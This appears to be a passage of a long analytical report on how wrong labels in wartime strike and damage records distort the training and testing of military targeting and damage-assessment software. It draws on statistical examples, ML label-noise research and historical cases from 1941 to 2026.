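Both methods depend on wrong labels standing out, as a single fuel lorry labelled "Scud launcher" would among a hundred correctly labelled lorries. If crews had labelled nearly all the lorries in the launch areas as launchers, each wrong label would match the labels around it, and the network would learn it as easily as a correct one. Such a method might even discard the few correct labels as errors. The experiments with random flips are therefore useful evidence about clerical mistakes, but they probably understate the harm from the errors found in combat records.

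### Errors that follow real difficulty

*Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2021) argues that errors concentrated in hard cases can be harmless. It considers people who label ambiguous cases in proportion to the true probabilities. If 70 percent of vehicles with a certain blurry shape are tanks, these people label 70 percent of them "tank" without knowing which ones are tanks. Many of the individual labels are wrong, but the share of "tank" labels for that shape is the same as it would be with perfect labels, so a program learns the same thing from either set.

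The general formula gives the same answer. For people who label this way, *a*(*x*) equals *p*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) equals 1 − *p*(*x*), so the term (1 − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)) is zero and *q*(*x*) equals *p*(*x*). Ahfock and McLachlan illustrate this with 500 simulated cases in which 24 percent of the labels are wrong.

Several such labels can be better than one correct label, because they show which cases are ambiguous. In a test on breast cancer data with 50 training cases, a program was wrong about 13 percent of the time when trained on the true labels, and 9 to 12 percent of the time when trained on labels from five simulated labellers for each case. The simulated labellers behaved as the theory assumes, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real people label this way.

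By this argument, the share of cases recorded as positive has to match the share that were truly positive in each kind of case, and this can be checked against wartime records. In 1941 about 60 percent of bomber crews claimed an attack, while 20 percent came within five miles of their target. Central Command counted 388 tanks destroyed from the air in the three heavy divisions of Iraq's Republican Guard, and analysts later found 166. In the centre of Qaiyara, 13 of 40 air strikes killed civilians, but the American-led coalition and the Iraqi air force together acknowledged one civilian death, so at most one of the 40 strikes was recorded as killing a civilian.

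Labelling was difficult in all three cases, which helps explain where the mistakes occurred. But people did not resolve their doubts in proportion to the evidence. Crews unsure of their position usually claimed the target, and officers with no evidence about civilians left the entry at zero. The errors would have been harmless only if people had chosen each label in doubtful cases about as often as it was true.

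The condition is more plausible for annotators who mark vehicles in drone footage, as for Ukraine's Avengers platform, because they gain nothing from calling a truck a tank. But even they may not label in proportion to their confidence. Someone who thinks a shape is 60 percent likely to be a tank will probably write "tank" every time, and a program trained on those labels will learn to treat such shapes as almost certainly tanks. Its yes-or-no answers will still be the best available, but its scores won't show which tanks are doubtful and which are obvious.

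Ahfock and McLachlan also assume that a mistake on one case is independent of mistakes on similar cases, and they name this as a gap in their model. In wartime records, one cause often produced the same mistake many times, as when aircrews took fuel lorries for Scud launchers. In their model, labels from a group of people can also never be worth less than the true label alone, which they acknowledge as a limit. At Minab, several reviews of the school left the same wrong entry in place. A developer who counted each review as a separate label would have made a program more confident that the school was a naval base.

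## What wrong labels do to test results

Developers normally test a model by setting aside part of the labelled data, training the model on the rest, and counting how often its answers match the labels it has never seen. This can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not that the labels are wrong if both parts come from the same records, because the test labels then contain the same kinds of mistake as the training labels.

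### A perfect score for wrong answers

Suppose an air force makes 1,000 strikes and destroys 200 targets. Its false-positive label rate is 30 percent, so it records 240 of the 800 misses as kills. Its false-negative label rate is 5 percent, so it records 10 of the 200 kills as misses. The records show 430 kills, of which 190 (44 percent) are real. In total, 250 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

A developer who tests four programs against these records would get the following scores:

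| Program | Score against the records | Truly right |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 75% | 100% |
| Copies the records, including their errors | 100% | 75% |
| Makes random mistakes in 10% of cases | 70% | 90% |
| Answers "miss" every time | 57% | 80% |

The copying program gets a perfect score, although it is right less often than a program that ignores the images and always answers "miss". The program that is always right finds all 200 kills, but only 190 of them are among the 430 in the records, so the developer would conclude that it had missed 56 percent of the kills.

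With two possible answers, a program and a record disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Let *m* be the share of cases the program gets wrong, *r* the share the records get wrong, and *j* the share that both get wrong. Then:

score = 1 − *m* − *r* + 2*j*

The last term is the credit a program gets for making the same mistakes as the records. A program scores better than a perfect one on this test whenever 2*j* is greater than *m*, that is, when more than half of its mistakes are also mistakes in the records.

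Even a developer who knows that a quarter of the labels are wrong can only work out a range for a program's true accuracy. A score of 90 percent could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 65 to 85 percent. In a test of 1,000 examples, a program at 65 percent has copied all 250 label errors and made 100 more of its own, while a program at 85 percent has copied 150 and corrected the other 100. Developers also tend to train many versions of a program and keep the one with the highest score, which favours versions that copy more of the errors.

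### Photographs with the wrong names

Wrong labels have distorted test results on ordinary photographs. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports a search for wrong labels in the test data of ten widely used collections. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged label that was checked. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the software flagged 5,440 of 50,000 labels, and the workers confirmed 2,916 as errors.

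Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 existing programs on ImageNet. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking almost unchanged, because most labels were already right. But on the mislabelled images for which the workers agreed on a better label, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Large networks probably learn more of the patterns in people's mistakes, though the researchers did not establish the cause.

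The reversal may be exaggerated. The software that flagged the labels used ResNet-50, one of the programs in the comparison, and the workers chose between the original label and the software's suggestion. That favours ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, and probably its smaller relative ResNet-18 too. The same pattern appeared in a second collection, but a network from one of the competing families had also helped to pick the images there.

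Northcutt and colleagues also simulated data with a higher share of label errors by removing correctly labelled images from the test. Once about 9 percent of the remaining images had a wrong original label, ResNet-18 was in fact more accurate than ResNet-50, although the larger ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels. Many combat records have far more errors. For example, two-thirds of British bomber crews' claims in the summer of 1941 were false.

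The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite images for the US military. In April 2025 it asked small companies for software to measure how well models work when the test labels are unreliable, according to HigherGov's *Tools for Test & Evaluation on Incompletely-Labeled Satellite Imagery Datasets*. It called label noise in test data a "key, unresolved issue" and said that existing tools for finding and correcting errors take too much human effort. It also warned that errors may vary with conditions such as cloud, which would make them systematic. The work covers automated target recognition, and companies have to do it on top-secret data.

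Software that searches for suspicious labels can help but misses many errors. Experts checked a random sample of the ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues' software had not flagged and found fault with 16 percent, often because the photograph fitted more than one category.

### Confidence and comparisons with people

Many programs attach a confidence score to each answer. Developers call a program calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90 percent confidence are right. When they check this against records with wrong labels, a program with badly misleading scores can pass.

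Suppose a program cannot distinguish among 1,000 strikes, each with a 20 percent chance of having destroyed its target. With the error rates above, the program learns to estimate 43 percent. The developer checks the test records, finds 430 recorded kills, and concludes that the estimate is exactly right, although it is more than twice the true probability. Anyone who knew both error rates could convert the 43 percent back to 20, but the records don't contain them.

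The same problem affects claims that software beats human analysts. Suppose a program scores 85 percent against the records, and an analyst with better evidence, who is always right, scores 75. The program appears ten points better, but its true accuracy is at most 90 percent, compared with the analyst's 100. Wrong labels can also favour people. If analysts wrote the reference labels, other analysts with the same training will tend to agree with those labels even where they are wrong. The figures usually cited for Maven, 60 percent against 84 percent for human analysts, therefore mean little unless we know who decided the right answers. The same is true of Ukraine's claim that its software detects 70 percent of targets.

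Some comparisons don't measure accuracy. The claim that 20 people using Maven matched a much larger Iraq War staff is about staff numbers. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the Iraq War staff at more than 2,000 and says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rate for either group. A paper from the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point makes a narrower claim, that algorithms can outdo people in identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

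### Software that assesses damage

Armed forces are also automating battle damage assessment, which supplies the damage labels. Defense One (2026) describes it as one of Maven's three core functions, along with generating targets and matching weapons to them. The Arms Control Association says Maven can review damage reports after an attack and automatically produce new output from them.

In April 2025 the NGA asked companies for a program that would find physical damage in commercial satellite or aerial images, according to HigherGov's *Capabilities for the Detection or Classification of Physical Damage using Remote Sensing*. The agency required confidence values that people can interpret and a clear statement of where, when and for what kinds of damage the program works. It expected people to review the results. It also asked companies to demonstrate performance on public data if possible,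 so that it could compare them.

However, public data may not contain the right answers. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) identified 11 public datasets for training programs that assess disaster damage to buildings. In all 11, people had labelled the damage from aerial images, and nobody had matched the labels to inspections on the ground. A program's score on such data therefore measures how well it agrees with people who looked at similar images.

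To find out how much the image source affects damage labels, Manzini and colleagues compared labels for 15,814 buildings that both satellites and drones had photographed after three American hurricanes. Both groups of labellers used the same damage scale, and the satellite group could not see the drone images or labels. The two labels differed for at least 29 percent of the buildings, and the satellite labels generally showed less damage. For every building that both groups labelled "major damage", there were more than two that the drone group labelled "major damage" and the satellite group labelled "minor damage" or "no damage". The two groups' totals were about the same only for "destroyed".

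Yet when the researchers compared labels from two satellite images of the same building, only about 7 percent differed. A developer who checked one satellite image against another would therefore have found the labels very consistent, even though labels from drone images of the same buildings differed in roughly a third of cases. The drone labels may also be wrong, because flood damage is often invisible from above. Hurricanes and bombs damage buildings differently, so these percentages do not apply directly to war. The agreement on "destroyed" is encouraging for collapsed buildings, but much less so for a bunker with a small hole in its roof.

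Labels for war damage come from similar sources. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) introduces 922 pairs of satellite images, with every pixel labelled, to train programs to find damaged buildings, farmland and greenhouses. Each pixel covers about three metres, which is too coarse to show most holes in a wall. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) uses images in which volunteers marked the visible craters and the dataset's creators reviewed the marks, so a crater that someone had already filled in would not count. *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images*, from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, calls conflict data scarce, incomplete and potentially biased.

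Developers who want to train on a new war also have to work quickly. In September 2025, the American software company Kitware won a Pentagon award of about $1 million to build a damage detector that needs very few labels. *Artificial Intelligence Multimodal Damage Assessment (AI-MDA)* (2025) explains that a region has few damaged buildings to learn from before a war or disaster begins. The approach makes sense, but with only a few dozen labels, a handful of wrong ones could distort both the training and any test.

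Some developers keep track of doubtful cases. After earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, a research lab used a platform called *HASTE* (2026) to map about 72,000 buildings. It flagged 8,400 as damaged and marked 3,000 as unknown because of cloud. Where overlapping satellite images gave conflicting results, it kept the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty for people to review. But the hurricane data suggest that this measure can greatly understate the true uncertainty, since the same damage may not be visible in any of the images.

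### When targeting and assessment share mistakes

An assessment program is a useful check on a targeting program only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a targeting program picks 1,000 targets, and 200 of them are decoys or civilian lorries. Aircraft strike all 1,000, and an assessment program then examines the pictures and accepts all 800 correct targets.

| Share of the 200 wrong targets that the assessment program also gets wrong | Wrong targets it reports | Apparent accuracy of the targeting program |
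|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 82% |
| 50% | 100 | 90% |
| 90% | 20 | 98% |

The targeting program's true accuracy is 80 percent in every row, but its measured accuracy rises as the two programs share more mistakes. If developers trained the next version on the assessment program's labels, its training data would include, in the worst case, 180 wrong targets recorded as successes. The Patriot system had even less separation in 1991, because the same computer launched the missiles and scored the results.

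The two programs could share mistakes if they learned from the same images, followed the same labelling rules, or started from the same general-purpose model. Programs from different developers could still share mistakes if both developers bought labels from one supplier. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* reports that Enabled Intelligence will label images for the NGA's computer-vision systems. The company is also helping Maxar, a satellite firm, to validate models under another NGA contract, according to Military Embedded Systems. Neither report suggests that the company reuses its training labels for validation. But if its staff follow the same written rules in both jobs, a mistake in the rules would appear in both the training data and the test.

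Human review doesn't fully solve the problem of wrong labels. In Maven, users check the software's labels, order strikes and watch the results on one platform. A reviewer who sees a box marked "launcher" before looking at the picture is not giving an independent opinion.

### The Air Force experiment of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental targeting program that reported 90 percent confidence but was right about 25 percent of the time. The case, which is often cited as proof that military AI is unreliable, is not an example of wrong labels.

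According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, developers started with oblique views, in which the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile. They then switched to a second sensor, and the program had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson blamed the developers for supplying "the wrong training data", meaning data from the wrong viewpoint, so every label could have been correct. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. He did not give the number of images or explain how confidence was measured, so the result is an anecdote about one program.

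A test on more oblique images would probably have missed the failure in this experiment. Some standard tests have a similar limit. The radar images that Fu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled come from a collection called MSTAR. In the version used in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), the training images show vehicles from an angle of 17 degrees and the test images from 15. The collection lists one serial number for each type, so the T-72 in the test is apparently the same tank as in the training images. MSTAR's labels should be excellent, since someone recorded which vehicle was on the ground, but a high score is weak evidence that a system would recognise a different T-72 seen from overhead.

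Damage assessment programs also do worse on disasters that were not in their training data. *Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) compares five designs using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged buildings that are correct with the share of damaged buildings found. For destroyed buildings, the best score was 78 percent on disasters that had appeared in training and 61 percent on new ones. For major damage, it fell from 42 to 33 percent. Inconsistent labels may partly explain the low scores for major damage, since people looking at different images often disagree about that category.

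Correcting labels would not have helped the Air Force program. Testing a program on new places and angles won't reveal wrong labels if the test answers still come from the same records.

### What a small, checked sample can show

To measure true accuracy, a developer needs answers that come from neither the records nor the software. One way is to pick cases at random and have investigators check each against a reference standard, without seeing the original label or the program's answer. The sample can be small, because its precision depends mainly on the number of cases checked and not on the size of the archive. If a share *p* of the answers in a sample of *n* cases is right, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). In percentage points, that gives:

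| Cases checked | If about 90% are right | If about 75% are right | If about 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8 | ±12 | ±14 |
| 100 | ±6 | ±8 | ±10 |
| 300 | ±3 | ±5 | ±6 |
| 1,000 | ±2 | ±3 | ±3 |

The United States hit 13,000 targets in 38 days in its 2026 war with Iran, Breaking Defense reports. Checking 300 of them would cover about 2 percent. Checking even 100 cases would expose the program that copied its records, because its score would drop from 100 percent to around 75.

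A sample of this size is much less useful for choosing between two good programs. Suppose one is right in 90 percent of 300 cases and the other in 88 percent, and they disagree on 30 cases. The first is then right in 18 of those and the second in 12. If the programs were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 36 percent of the time.

Small samples also provide little information about rare errors. If investigators check 300 targets and find no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 percent, which would mean 130 wrong targets among 13,000. For a 95 percent chance of finding even one error of a kind that affects one target in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000. Estimates for particular conditions are less precise too. If only 30 of the 300 cases are at night and 90 percent of those are right, the margin of error for night strikes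 is around 11 points. Investigators can check more night cases, but then they have to give each one less weight in the overall average.

If investigators can't settle 30 of the 300 cases, and the program is right in 243 of the other 270, its accuracy is somewhere between 81 and 91 percent, depending on how many of the unsettled cases it got right. That range doesn't include sampling error. Checking more cases won't narrow the ten-point gap if one in ten still can't be settled.

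The sample must also include targets that nobody struck. In this invented example, software searches an area containing 10,000 vehicles, and analysts review everything it flags before a strike:

| | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| In the area | 500 | 9,500 |
| Flagged by the software | 360 | 440 |
| Struck after the analysts' review | 360 | 40 |

A check of the 400 struck vehicles would show that 90 percent were military, but that is the combined accuracy of the software and the analysts. Only 45 percent of the software's flags were right, and the analysts removed most of the mistakes. A commander who mistook the 90 percent for the software's accuracy might decide that the analysts were unnecessary. Without them, more than half of the vehicles struck would be civilian.

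Checking the rejected flags would reveal this, but not the 140 military vehicles that the software never flagged. To estimate how many it missed, investigators also have to sample the other 9,200 vehicles. The check that found Lavender wrong about 10 percent of the time covered only people Lavender had marked, so it could not measure how many militants the program had missed.

Finding missed targets takes a much larger sample because they are rare. Among 300 randomly chosen unflagged vehicles, investigators would expect to find about five military ones. That result would be consistent with about 50 to 350 missed military vehicles in the whole area, so the software might have found anywhere from half to almost 90 percent of the military vehicles. A sample of 3,000 would narrow the range to about 66 to 78 percent. However, investigators would have to identify all 3,000, and many would have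 driven away before anyone could look. Testers can avoid that by staging an exercise in which they know every vehicle, but vehicles parked on a training range may look quite different from an enemy's vehicles hidden in a village.

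## What the cases share, and how well corrections have worked

The seven cases involve claims about raids, tanks, missiles, people and one school. The table gives the main error in each. Britain and the Gulf War have two rows each because each case involves two kinds of claim. The last column shows the time between the record and the better evidence against it.

| Case | Kind of label | Direction of error | Size | What revealed it | Delay |
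|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British night raids, 1941 | Attack on the target | Success overstated | 67% of claims false | Photographs from the bombers | Up to 11 weeks |
| Tank claims at Mortain, 1944 | Damage | Enemy losses overstated | About 90% of 84 claims unsupported | Scientists searching the battlefield | 5 to 13 days |
| Scud launchers, 1991 | Identity | Enemy losses overstated | None of about 80 kills confirmed | Postwar survey and UN inspectors | About two years |
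| Patriot interceptions, 1991 | Damage | Success overstated | 96% claimed, strong evidence for 9% | Congressional investigators | About a year and a half |
| Tanks in Kosovo, 1999 | Damage | Enemy losses overstated | 15% to 86% of 181 claims wrong | Ground team and a review of each strike | One to three months after the war |
| American strikes on ISIS | Outcome | Civilian harm understated | Probably over 85% of deadly strikes recorded as harmless | Journalists visiting the sites | Months to years |
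| Militants killed in Gaza | Identity | Enemy losses overstated | 20,000 announced, 8,900 in the army's database | Leaked database | Seven months |
| Ukrainian drone strikes | Damage | Enemy losses overstated in one brigade | Share unknown | Neighbouring units and a journalist | Not public |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Identity | Civilian site recorded as military | One entry | The strike itself | About ten years |

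### Enemy losses too high, civilian harm too low

Except for the old entry at Minab, all of these errors made the force that kept the records look more successful or less harmful. But people usually investigate a claim because it looks too good, so a list of investigated claims probably contains more exaggeration than military records in general.

Some claims are too low. Central Command credited air attacks with destroying 142 armoured personnel carriers in three Iraqi divisions, and analysts later counted 203. In 1944, medium bomber crews destroyed about 700 vehicles beside the Seine that they never claimed. According to Toeppel's *Kursk – Mythen und Wirklichkeit einer Schlacht* (2009), a German air corps claimed 43 Soviet aircraft on 8 July 1943, during the Battle of Kursk, while the two Soviet air armies facing it lost 60. Official overcounts of civilian deaths are much harder to find.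 The nearest example is a 2025 strike in Yemen for which the Pentagon accepted five deaths and Airwars had recorded three or four.

The direction of the error depends largely on what record-keepers write when the outcome is unclear. The US Army scored a Patriot engagement as a kill if nobody reported damage on the ground. The coalition fighting the Islamic State recorded no civilian deaths if nobody reported any. By contrast, the CIA counted damage to Iraqi tanks only if it showed clearly in intelligence such as satellite images, and Ukraine's programme gives no points for a strike without video. The CIA and Ukrainian rules leave out real kills, even though the attacking side wrote them. A developer who knows the rule for doubtful cases can therefore often predict the direction of a dataset's error before anyone has checked the data.

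### Comparing the causes

Poor visibility explains why errors are concentrated in places such as the Ruhr in 1941 or the Iraqi desert at night, but not why they mostly overstate success. A pilot who can't see the target should overlook a real kill about as easily as he imagines a false one.

Incentives explain more, but the checkers' incentives seem to matter more than the claimants'. Ukrainian crews earn equipment for every hit. Typhoon pilots earned nothing comparable, yet about nine in ten of their claims at Mortain had no support. The difference is that the Ukrainian ministry has a reason to reject false claims, since it gives out equipment for each one it accepts. A checker with a stake in the result can still be honest if the evidence is plain enough, as the RAF's own investigators were at Mortain.

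Some claims are too far from the truth for bad visibility alone to explain them. Toeppel describes Soviet air force reports from Kursk that the German 9th Panzer Division lost 70 tanks in 20 minutes. The division lost 25 tanks beyond repair in the whole offensive. Soviet pilots also reported nearly wiping out the 17th Panzer Division, which was not in the battle.

Differences in definition can make a false record look accurate. The usual figure for British losses in Operation Goodwood, an attack in Normandy in July 1944, is 493 tanks. The history website Panzerworld found that this figure includes every tank that was not ready for combat, even those that mechanics could repair within a day, and estimates that about 150 were written off. German claims come close to 493, which makes them seem reliable. In one case that can be checked directly, a German tank battalion claimed 40 Shermans from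 a British regiment that lost only 26 tanks that day, including those it later repaired.

Out-of-date entries like the one at Minab go uncorrected, and civilian deaths go uncounted, because nobody looks. The fastest corrections in the table came in 1941 and 1944, when the British checked their own claims during the fighting because they wanted the results for the next operation. The slowest came where the responsible force saw no need to check.

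### How the German army discounted its own claims

The longest-running correction took place on the Eastern Front. To estimate how many tanks the Soviet Union had left, the German army's intelligence department there, Fremde Heere Ost (Foreign Armies East), added up the tanks that German units claimed to have destroyed and deducted a fixed percentage. Panzerworld has collected the rates from the wartime files.

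For most of 1942, the department deducted 20 percent from tank claims. From December it deducted 35 percent, 20 for miscounting and double counting and 15 for tanks that the Soviets could repair. In July 1943 it raised the rate to 50 percent. It later applied that rate to the previous seven months too, because German troops had come across many repaired tanks, and it wondered whether even 50 percent was enough. In its final figures for 1944, the rate was 20 percent in most months for army claims and still 50 percent for air force claims.

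| Year | Units claimed | After discount | Soviet losses | Discounted total compared with losses | Discount that would have matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 22,246 | 22,000 | 20,500 | 7% too high | 8% |
| 1942 | 21,367 | 16,200 | 15,100 | 7% too high | 29% |
| 1943 | 37,164 | 18,580 | 23,500 | 21% too low | 37% |
| 1944 | 32,257 | 23,519 | 23,700 | 1% too low | 27% |

The result for 1944 looks almost perfect because the department revised its deductions for most months of that year, and the table uses its last figures. For January to April, it first deducted 50 percent, then 30, then 20. With the first rate listed for each month, the total for 1944 would have been about 18,800, or 21 percent too low, the same shortfall as in 1943. Panzerworld had to estimate the order of the documents, and it doesn't explain why the rates fell. The department may have chosen the lower rates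 to fit other evidence of Soviet strength.

The close match also flatters the method because the Soviet figures cover losses from every cause. A Soviet document on the fighting around Orel and Kursk, translated by the blog Tank Archives (2014), attributes 2,971 lost tanks as follows:

| Cause | Tanks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery fire | 1,393 | 47% |
| Fire | 949 | 32% |
| Mines | 209 | 7% |
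| Aircraft | 187 | 6% |
| Breakdown | 127 | 4% |
| Abandoned on the battlefield | 55 | 2% |
| Drowned | 29 | 1% |

Mines, breakdowns, abandonment and drowning account for about 14 percent of Soviet tank losses in one operation. If that share held for 1944, German guns and aircraft destroyed about 20,400 tanks, and the discounted total was 16 percent too high. The same adjustment changes the 1943 figure from 21 percent too low to 8 percent too low. These figures are rough, because the share comes from a single operation and German units may have claimed some tanks that mines had stopped. Military Review's *Losses of Soviet and German armored vehicles in 1943. Kursk Bulge* adds that the Soviet totals for permanent losses include some tanks that went for major repairs and came back, which would also make the true number of destroyed tanks lower than the one in the table.

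Scholars support the view that the Germans overclaimed, and that 50 percent was too large a deduction in 1943. Toeppel, drawing on a statistical study of Kursk, says German claims that summer were about 40 percent above the real losses, which implies a discount of 29 percent. A few pages later he says 30 to 40 percent of the reports were wrong, which implies a discount of the same size. The 37 percent discount that would have fitted the whole year is within the 30 to 40 percent range.

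Panzerworld reaches the opposite conclusion for Kursk. It finds that even after the 50 percent cut, German claims from 5 July to 31 August came to 8,125 tanks, 34 percent more than the 6,064 the Soviets lost in three operations. But the claims cover the entire Eastern Front, and the Red Army was also attacking elsewhere that summer, so Toeppel's estimate is more reliable.

Captain Rolf Henning, who commanded a German battalion of heavy tank destroyers, counted the wrecks himself when his unit advanced over the previous day's battlefield. He found the claims about 30 percent too high, because several crews had fired at the same tank and each reported it when it burned. Correcting for this would mean reducing the claims by about 23 percent. He could count wrecks only on ground that the Germans had just taken, where the Soviets had little chance to recover damaged tanks. In a retreat, more of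 the claimed tanks would have gone back into service.

### Why one rate cannot fit every claim

A discount that is accurate over a year can be badly wrong for a single day or unit. On 8 July 1943 the same air corps that had underclaimed its aircraft kills reported 84 tanks destroyed. Only 11 of the 84 had caught fire, and a tank normally counted as a total loss only if it had burnt out or exploded. Toeppel concludes that the corps destroyed at most 11, whereas the standard 50 percent cut would have left 42.

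The share of disabled tanks that could be repaired also varied widely. The Dupuy Institute's *Soviet Damaged versus Destroyed Tanks at Kursk* (2018) lists the tanks destroyed and damaged in each Soviet unit. In one tank corps, 69 of 108 disabled tanks were destroyed (64 percent), and in another, 37 of 167 (22 percent). A German analyst who had counted every disabled tank correctly would have had to deduct 36 percent for the first corps and 78 percent for the second to get the number destroyed, but the department had allowed 15 points for repairs.

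A discount also works only if people exaggerate by a fairly steady proportion. For 5 to 15 July 1943, the German air force's records list 1,624 Soviet aircraft destroyed. Toeppel confirmed at least 1,182 losses from Soviet documents and suggests that deducting about 30 percent from such claims is usually realistic. He could not find a similar rule for Soviet claims. One Soviet air army claimed more than 400 German aircraft in four days, about ten times the real number, and other claims were wrong by quite different proportions.

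For a developer, the main weakness of a discount is that it doesn't show which claims are false, so a program trained on the individual claims would still learn from the false ones.

### Correcting a recorded rate

A more general correction uses both error rates. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review it. With *a* as the false-positive label rate and *b* as the false-negative label rate, it is:

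true rate = (recorded rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

This is the equation for what a program learns from wrong labels, solved for the true rate. If an air force records 43 percent of its strikes as kills, *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.05, the true rate is 0.13 / 0.65, or 20 percent. The answer changes a great deal if someone gets *a* slightly wrong:

| Assumed *a* (with *b* = 0.05) | Estimated true rate |
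|---|---|
| 0.20 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.30 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 13% |
| 0.40 | 5% |
| 0.45 | −4% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the last row shows that 0.45 can't be right. The other rows all look plausible.

Near the correct answer, a one-point error in *a* moves the estimate by (1 − *p*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) points, where *p* is the true rate, and a one-point error in *b* moves it by *p* / (1 − *a* − *b*) points. Here those shifts are 1.2 and 0.3 points. When successes are uncommon, an investigator should therefore put most effort into measuring how often misses are recorded as kills.

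For civilian deaths, the difficulty is measuring *b*. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in one in 157 of its strikes in Iraq, or 0.64 percent. If *a* is zero, the true rate is 11 percent when *b* is 0.94 and 21 percent when *b* is 0.97. Nobody could measure *b* precisely enough to tell these apart, so the formula cannot replace visiting the sites.

Edwards and colleagues also stress that the validation study used to estimate error rates has its own uncertainty. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors reduces this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 10 percent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of *a*, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. Combat investigators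 have the same problem, because they need many confirmed misses to measure *a*, and a miss leaves much less evidence than a destroyed target.

Surveying more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a test's error rates. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) discusses a Spanish survey of 61,075 people, about 5 percent of whom tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies. The test missed about 18 percent of infections. Its estimated false-positive rate was zero, but the validation data were consistent with a rate as high as 3.5 percent. The formula gives a true infection rate of 6.1 percent with the first value and 1.9 percent with the second.

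In a similar study in Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people tested positive, and the researchers estimated that 2.75 percent of residents had antibodies, with a range of 2.01 to 3.49 percent. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) repeats the calculation, treating the test's error rates as uncertain, and gets 1.89 percent, with a range of 0.09 to 3.51 percent. Military claims that give a single corrected figure without a range deserve suspicion too.

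The error rates must also match the cases being corrected. In the earlier example, 100 crews were sent to French ports and 100 to the Ruhr, and 60 and 65 claimed an attack. The false-positive label rate was 33 percent for the ports, 63 percent for the Ruhr and 51 percent for both together. Correcting both groups with the combined rate gives 18 percent for the ports and 28 percent for the Ruhr, when the true figures are 40 and about 6. The average is right, but the Ruhr still ranks above the ports. Edwards and colleagues' remedy is to use separate error rates for each group, which requires checking enough cases in each one.

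If investigators can check 300 random strikes from the archive, they don't need the formula. In the example with a 20 percent true rate, counting the real kills among the 300 gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Using the same 300 cases to estimate *a* and *b* and then applying the formula to the whole archive gives a margin of about 7 points. The formula is more useful for records that nobody can check any longer, if reliable error rates exist for similar records.

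### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Cost | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat discount | Too many claims overall | Which claims are false, and differences between units or places | Almost nothing once the rate is known | The force's intelligence staff |
| Two-source rule | Claims without supporting evidence | Mistakes that both sources share, and real results with only one source | Cameras and checkers for every strike | The force or its ministry |
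| Ground survey of a sample | False kills, wrong identities, wrong causes, civilian deaths | Wrecks that someone removed, and effects that leave no wreck | A small team and safe access | Whoever holds the ground |
| Outside investigators | Errors the force has no reason to look for | Cases they can't reach, or that depend on secret intelligence | Months or years, and often danger | Journalists, auditors or monitoring groups |

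A flat discount is the least useful correction for training data because it is the only one that leaves the individual labels unchanged. It also depends on the other corrections, because the right rate has to come from a survey or from the enemy's records.

How much a two-source rule can improve a record depends on the second source. Drone footage of the burning tank adds far more than a satellite's detection of a flash, which adds almost nothing. The rule doesn't catch mistakes that look the same from every camera, such as a family mistaken for fighters. Some real results have only one source, and recording them as failures would replace one systematic error with another, so the checkers need an "unknown" label for them.

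Ground surveys may take less labor than they appear to. In Kosovo, about 200 people spent nine weeks comparing 1,955 pilot reports with other sources, or nearly one person-week per report. The ground team of 30 to 35 people visited 429 places in July, or about a third of a person-week per place, not counting transport and security. The ground survey was possible only because the Yugoslav army had left, and no American team could do the same in Iran or Yemen. A force can also choose not to inspect sites it has access to. In the 1,311 assessments of civilian harm that Khan obtained, investigators had visited one site.

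Outside investigators found most of the errors whose correction made a force look worse, but they depend on that force for its records and for any change to them. Khan had to sue for the assessments and got fewer than half of them. The GAO could get the Army's evidence on the Patriot because it works for Congress, and the Army lowered its claims after congressional investigators asked for the records. Journalists don't have that power. They have shown that more than 150 people died at Minab, but the United States still hasn't conceded any of the deaths.

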